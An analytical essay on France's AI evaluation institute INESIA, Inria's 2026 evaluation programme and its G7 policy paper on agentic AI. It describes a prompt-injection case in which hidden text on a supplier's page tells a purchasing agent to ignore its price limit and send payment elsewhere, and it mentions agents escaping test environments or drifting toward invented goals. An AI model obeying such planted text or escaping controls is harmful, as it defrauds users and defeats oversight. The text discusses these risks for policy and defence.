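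Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests in both French and Swahili. If the automatic judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the rate it reports, when the true rate is p, is

p × s + (1 − p) × f

If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in both French and Swahili, a judge that catches 90% of the harmful answers in French and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones will report a rate of 13.5%. If the judge catches only 60% of the harmful answers in Swahili, with the same rate of false alarms, it will report 10.5%, making the model look safer in Swahili. To correct the figures, people who speak each language have to check a sample of the judge's decisions. No single institute is likely to have enough such people for every language that matters, which is a strong practical argument for the network.

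A week after INESIA's launch, ANSSI presented *Développer la confiance dans l’IA* (2025), a joint analysis of the risks to AI systems. It gives strategic recommendations for building and integrating AI systems. Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, as did CNIL and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The German and Canadian cybersecurity authorities were among those that signed the English version. According to ANSSI, the analysis followed consultations with public and private organisations that had experience of AI. All four members of INESIA took part, but most of the work must have preceded the launch, so the analysis is better evidence of their earlier cooperation than of what INESIA added.

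### The evaluation programme of September 2026

By 2026 the systems to be tested had changed. At the OPECST hearing, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, listed AI agents first among three recent developments. Large language models can now act as agents or direct several others, so they can automate complex tasks and act on the real world. Gerbeau said this raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. He spoke only in passing, but he treated loss of control as a current problem, which the 2016 white paper had not done. Inria (2026) then published a policy paper on agentic AI in July.

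Agents need different tests from chatbots. An evaluator can score a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps and can reach a correct result even after a forbidden action, such as opening a file the user had not authorised it to read. The evaluator has to build a realistic environment, record every action, and repeat the task often enough to catch rare failures. The environment also has to be secure, because a capable agent might find a way out of it.

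On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the CNRS information service, describes it as part of Inria's work as Programme Agency and of France 2030. The notice's title presents the programme as a scientific roadmap for AI evaluation and security. The programme closely matches the one Le Voyer described at the start of 2025 as one of INESIA's missions. Many researchers from Inria and elsewhere were already helping to plan it at that time.

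Almost twenty months passed between INESIA's launch and the announcement. That is quicker than the joint AI research programme, which waited nearly two years for its first funds, but slow for a field in which new models appear every month. The €13.5 million is also modest, at less than a fifth of the €73 million for the joint research programme and less than half of the €30 million planned for the grand challenge on trust. If a researcher costs €100,000 a year in total, it would pay for 27 people for five years, before any spending on computing.

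### Independence, resources and access to models

*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, proposed a different design: a French AI authority whose main task would be to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help AI companies manage those risks. It argued that France had fallen behind the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, which had all announced safety institutes in late 2023, and it called for an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step. INESIA provides the evaluation centre, a little later than proposed, but it is not an authority.

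INESIA's independence is limited. The SGDSN works for the prime minister, and the DGE exists to support French business. If INESIA found a serious fault in a leading French model, the officials who steer it would also have reasons to protect the company. CNIL, by contrast, is an independent authority that can investigate both companies and the state, although it cannot fine the state. France also has a diplomatic interest in INESIA. In December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* described France as far behind the United States and China in creating AI models, but trying to gain influence in AI safety by promoting its national institute's expertise.

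Alahari argues that Inria, as a public research institute, is "a neutral actor" that can work with everyone. This is fair with regard to rivalry between companies, since Inria does not sell a competing chatbot. But Inria also coordinates research for a government strategy that promotes AI, and it creates companies, including Probabl, which develops the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn. LNE offers companies services to help them deal with the AI Act. These ties bring expertise that a separate regulator might struggle to recruit. Publishing test methods and results, including unfavourable ones, would allow outsiders to check the members' work without cutting these ties.

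Staff numbers are a more immediate constraint. LNE's AI evaluation department had fifteen engineers and PhDs in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), a profile of its head. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and trainees regularly join them. Inria can draw on a much larger pool of researchers, but they have their own projects, and they can write a good research paper without testing every new model on time. The shortage is worse because INESIA has to cover medical software and recruitment tools as well as the most advanced models.

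Computing power is scarce as well. Jean Ponce, a computer-vision researcher who works with an Inria team, told the OPECST hearing that public research remained strong in vision and robotics, and rejected the idea that industry dominates AI research as a whole. But Ponce acknowledged that academic laboratories struggle to get the computing capacity that large language models require.

Access matters even more for the strongest models, because their developers keep them on their own servers. With ordinary access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, as RegalIA does with a shopping site. With deeper access, the evaluator can switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do, or inspect its internal activity. Anyone with suitable computers can do this with a model whose parameters are public. For other models, INESIA needs the developer's consent, because the AI Act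 gives the European Commission, rather than INESIA, the power to demand access to general-purpose models. INESIA's membership of the network may help it obtain results from institutes with better access, but it would depend on tests it could not repeat.

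## The policy paper on agentic AI, 2026

Inria's Programme Agency produced *Agentic AI: Deployment, Adoption and Impacts* (2026) while INESIA was preparing to test AI agents. The paper advises governments on how to use agents and was written for the digital working group of the G7, which France chaired that year. The working group received a five-page version dated 6 May, three weeks before the G7's digital ministers met. The 25-page full version is dated June, and Inria announced both publicly in July. The two versions differ in places, including on whether existing law is enough.

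### How Inria made the paper

Eight people at the Programme Agency, including Fabien Le Voyer, coordinated the work. They reviewed the scientific literature, surveyed 30 companies and held five workshops with more than 80 participants from universities, government and industry in all G7 countries. Two researchers at Télécom Paris advised on the law, according to their research group, FinAI-Lab (2026).

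The countries probably did not contribute equally. Of the 15 researchers Inria thanks by name, 13 work in France, seven of them at Inria. Eight of the 12 outside experts come from Canadian organizations, and nobody on either list has a German affiliation.

Twenty-five of the 30 companies had a "very strong" intention to explore or invest in agents, and about a third of those who answered already had them in production. But only seven thought the technology stable enough for real use, and 13 (43%) chose reliability or control problems as their main obstacle. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure would be about 27% to 61%. Inria does not describe how it chose the companies, and those already interested in agents were probably more likely to reply.

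Workshops are a good way to find risks that a single discipline would miss, and a small survey can show what worries early users, but neither can establish how often agents cause harm. Inria also recommends dozens of safeguards without testing any of them, so these are informed proposals that still need experiments.

### What counts as agentic AI

Inria describes agentic systems as able to respond to signals from their environment, plan actions, carry them out and reflect on the results. For example, a clinic could ask such a system to reorder examination gloves for at most €500, with delivery by Friday.

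1. The system perceives its situation by reading the request, the stock database and its memory of past orders.
2. A planning agent divides the goal into smaller tasks: work out the quantity, find suppliers, compare offers and place the order.
3. A second agent acts by searching suppliers' websites. It finds 40 boxes for €460 and prepares an order.
4. A critic agent reflects on the result. It notices that the gloves would arrive on Monday and sends the task back to the planner.
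5. The search agent finds another supplier, which charges €490 and delivers on Thursday. The system asks the clinic's manager to approve the purchase, places the order and saves the supplier's name in its memory.

A chatbot would have listed suppliers without placing the order. Ordinary purchasing software could have placed it, but only by following rules a programmer had written in advance.

Inria compares four published definitions of agentic AI and concludes that all of them include some autonomy in pursuing a goal and several agents working together in contact with their environment. However, two of the definitions, one by the AI researcher Laurence Devillers and one from a technical survey, describe autonomous systems without requiring more than one agent. Elsewhere, Inria attributes coordination between agents to "more advanced configurations". The paper therefore leaves unclear whether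 a single powerful agent counts as agentic AI, although a clear definition is its second priority.

### Traceability, control and harm

If the clinic receives the wrong gloves, someone has to find out why. The cause may be an old entry in the system's memory, an unannounced update of the language model or a web page that has since changed. Inria recommends logging every instruction, memory access, tool call and intermediate reasoning step, recording the version of each component, and fixing the random choices that make a model's answers vary. The log also has to contain what the agent read, because otherwise a decision can't be repeated once the supplier's page has changed. Inria also recommends keeping as little personal data as possible, for as short a time as possible, but does not explain how to reconcile this with such complete logs.

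Errors are more serious in an agent than in a chatbot because later steps build on earlier ones. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Inria recommends checkpoints between agents. If these caught and corrected 80% of the errors, the success rate would rise to about 90%. Real checks may do less well, since a critic built on the same model as the other agents can make the same mistakes.

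Inria defines controllability as people's ability to reliably influence, limit and redirect a system. During a long task, an agent may reinterpret its instructions or invent intermediate goals, and drift away from what the user wanted. Inria's remedies include checkpoints where a person can inspect and stop the process, isolated environments, limits on access to tools, and regular drills for the people in charge. Inria admits that these techniques remain limited and is "not confident" they will keep up with the growing abilities of autonomous AI. For riskier uses, it suggests mandatory human oversight or delaying deployment until better controls exist.

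This warning is much stronger than the 2016 white paper's call for moderate attention to loss of control. The short version omits the warning. It lists controllability and the detection of drifting goals as "scientific gaps" but does not mention the possibility of delay.

### Strategic autonomy, a definition and research

The short version presents the nine priorities as "ordered by urgency". Inria gives a reason for each priority but no criterion for the order.

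Inria puts strategic autonomy first because a few providers dominate the market for agents. It advises governments to support domestic products at every level, from the underlying models to the computers that run them, and to use several suppliers. In the short version, Inria calls this priority "sovereignty". Soon afterwards, at the Évian summit in June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The scheme illustrates the risk of depending on a few providers, because a country that needs it can also be excluded from it.

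The second priority is a definition precise enough for regulators, which a widely accepted authority would adopt and update. The need for one looked more pressing in late 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. But the European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". Inria agrees that the Act applies.

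A definition could still help regulators decide which systems need extra tests, but one based on the number of agents would work badly because a developer could avoid it by building the same functions into a single agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a sounder approach, advising providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than by classifying its design. In the clinic's case, the external action that matters is spending money.

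Research comes third, supported by short grants in targeted areas and access to the best tools. Short grants suit a field that changes every few months, but they are less suited to some of the scientific gaps Inria identifies, such as formally verifying an autonomous system's reasoning, which is likely to take years.

### Legal responsibility and the AI Act

Suppose the clinic's system orders 400 boxes instead of 40. The clinic set the goal, one company built the agent, another trained the model, and the supplier's website may have displayed the quantity badly. Inria's fourth priority is to define how developers, deployers and users share liability, but Inria does not propose a division. It suggests testing systems in real conditions before release, examining how contract law applies when agents make agreements, and requiring insurance for some risky agents. Insurance could pay the clinic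 while the companies argue over liability, though insurers would have little past data for setting prices.

Inria also identifies cases that the AI Act's authors did not have in mind:

| Rule in the AI Act | Inria's concern |
|---|---|
| Article 5: ban on harmful manipulation | A hijacked agent can harm its user by acting in the user's name, without influencing the user's behaviour |
| Article 14: human oversight | The duties cover developers and professional users, but private individuals also run agents |
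| Article 50: transparency | The rule assumes a person on one side, but agents also deal with each other and with online shops |
| Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Small agents below the threshold may create a systemic risk together |

The last problem arises, for example, when twenty models are each trained with 10²⁴ operations. Together they use 2 × 10²⁵, but none crosses the threshold. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. This helps it identify a single unusually capable model but doesn't address a large group of ordinary ones.

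Inria's two versions draw different conclusions. In the short version, existing rules "appear as sufficient" and need clarification more than additions. The full version relays six changes proposed by the Europe Technology Policy Committee, a group of computing experts, including compulsory tests of how agents interact and collective liability for harm that no single agent caused. The full version also criticises Articles 14 and 50 but leaves them off its list of provisions to review, while the short version includes them. Inria also mistakenly cites Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for the duty to analyse systemic risks, then correctly cites Article 34. The legal chapter is more useful as a list of questions than as a guide to compliance.

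European law has since changed. In July the Commission published guidelines on Article 50 with wording specific to AI agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission still says the duty applies when an agent interacts with people or generates content, so it only partly covers Inria's case of two agents negotiating. The EU also published amendments that month giving companies more time to meet some obligations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

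More time will help only if the technology becomes easier to trace. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The existing rules are already demanding for such agents, but evidence of compliance is lacking.

### Cybersecurity and the other priorities

The fifth priority is to base governance on the expected effects on society, work and the environment, with advice from lawyers, economists and psychologists as well as engineers. The sixth is an energy score for models and groups of agents. Inria cites a comparison of five web agents in which energy use on the same tasks varied tenfold, and the most efficient agent also performed best. A fair score would have to measure energy per completed task. For example, an agent that uses 2 watt-hours per attempt but succeeds half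 the time needs 4 watt-hours per success, more than the 3.3 needed by an agent that uses 3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time.

Cybersecurity comes seventh. Inria is concerned because agents constantly take in outside material and because the secrecy of many commercial models prevents thorough audits. A supplier's web page could contain hidden text telling the clinic's agent to ignore the price limit and send the payment elsewhere. If the agent mistakes the text for an instruction and stores it in memory, the attack can also affect later orders. Inria recommends separating instructions from other input, watching for such attacks and giving each agent only the access it needs. Limiting access is the most dependable of these defences because it works even when the agent is fooled. For example, a search agent with no ability to make payments can't send money to a thief.

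In a footnote, Inria says it put cybersecurity outside the paper's scope because the possible impacts and number of challenges called for dedicated work, and because a separate G7 cyber group was also studying AI. These are fair reasons for a short chapter, but not for ranking the problem seventh in urgency. Agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that Inria announced the paper. *Coordinating control*, an article on governing agents in the summit publication *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, begins with the danger that agents could run an entire cyberattack without skilled human operators.

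The eighth priority is research on jobs, the loss of skills and "cognitive surrender", in which people stop questioning an AI system's output. Inria worries particularly about junior programmers who direct agents without learning how the underlying software works. The last priority is public education, which includes teaching people how agents differ from other software.

### What the G7 took up

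The G7 digital ministers adopted their declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026). Agentic AI appears in it only once, in the title of Inria's paper. The ministers "note" the French presidency's efforts on the paper in a passage about the energy and resources that AI uses. Elsewhere they "welcome" or "commend" work they want to endorse more warmly. FinAI-Lab presents the citation as international recognition, which is true only in a weak sense, because the ministers did not adopt any of the nine priorities as advice on agents.

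| Inria's priority | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic autonomy | Support for open AI; a competition summit on computing power, data, energy and talent |
| 2. Definition of agentic AI | Shared vocabulary for open AI, but none for agents |
| 3. Research | Talks on making risk assessments comparable |
| 4. Legal security | Nothing specific to agents |
| 5. Governance based on impacts | General support for "human-centric" AI |
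| 6. Energy score | Voluntary sharing of knowledge, including on measurement |
| 7. Cybersecurity | Recognition that AI has vulnerabilities and that attackers may misuse it |
| 8. Workforce | Preparing workers for changes in their professions |
| 9. Public education | AI literacy and skills, mainly for smaller companies |

Much of this continues work by earlier G7 presidencies, so the overlap is poor evidence of Inria's influence. Energy is the most likely exception, because the ministers cite the paper on that subject. France had wanted shared methods for measuring the environmental impact of digital technology, according to the French G7 Presidency's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026). The United States resisted. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) quotes the French digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, as saying that France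 aimed to get Washington to accept that the subject needed discussion at all. The seven governments were far from being able to agree on an audited energy score.
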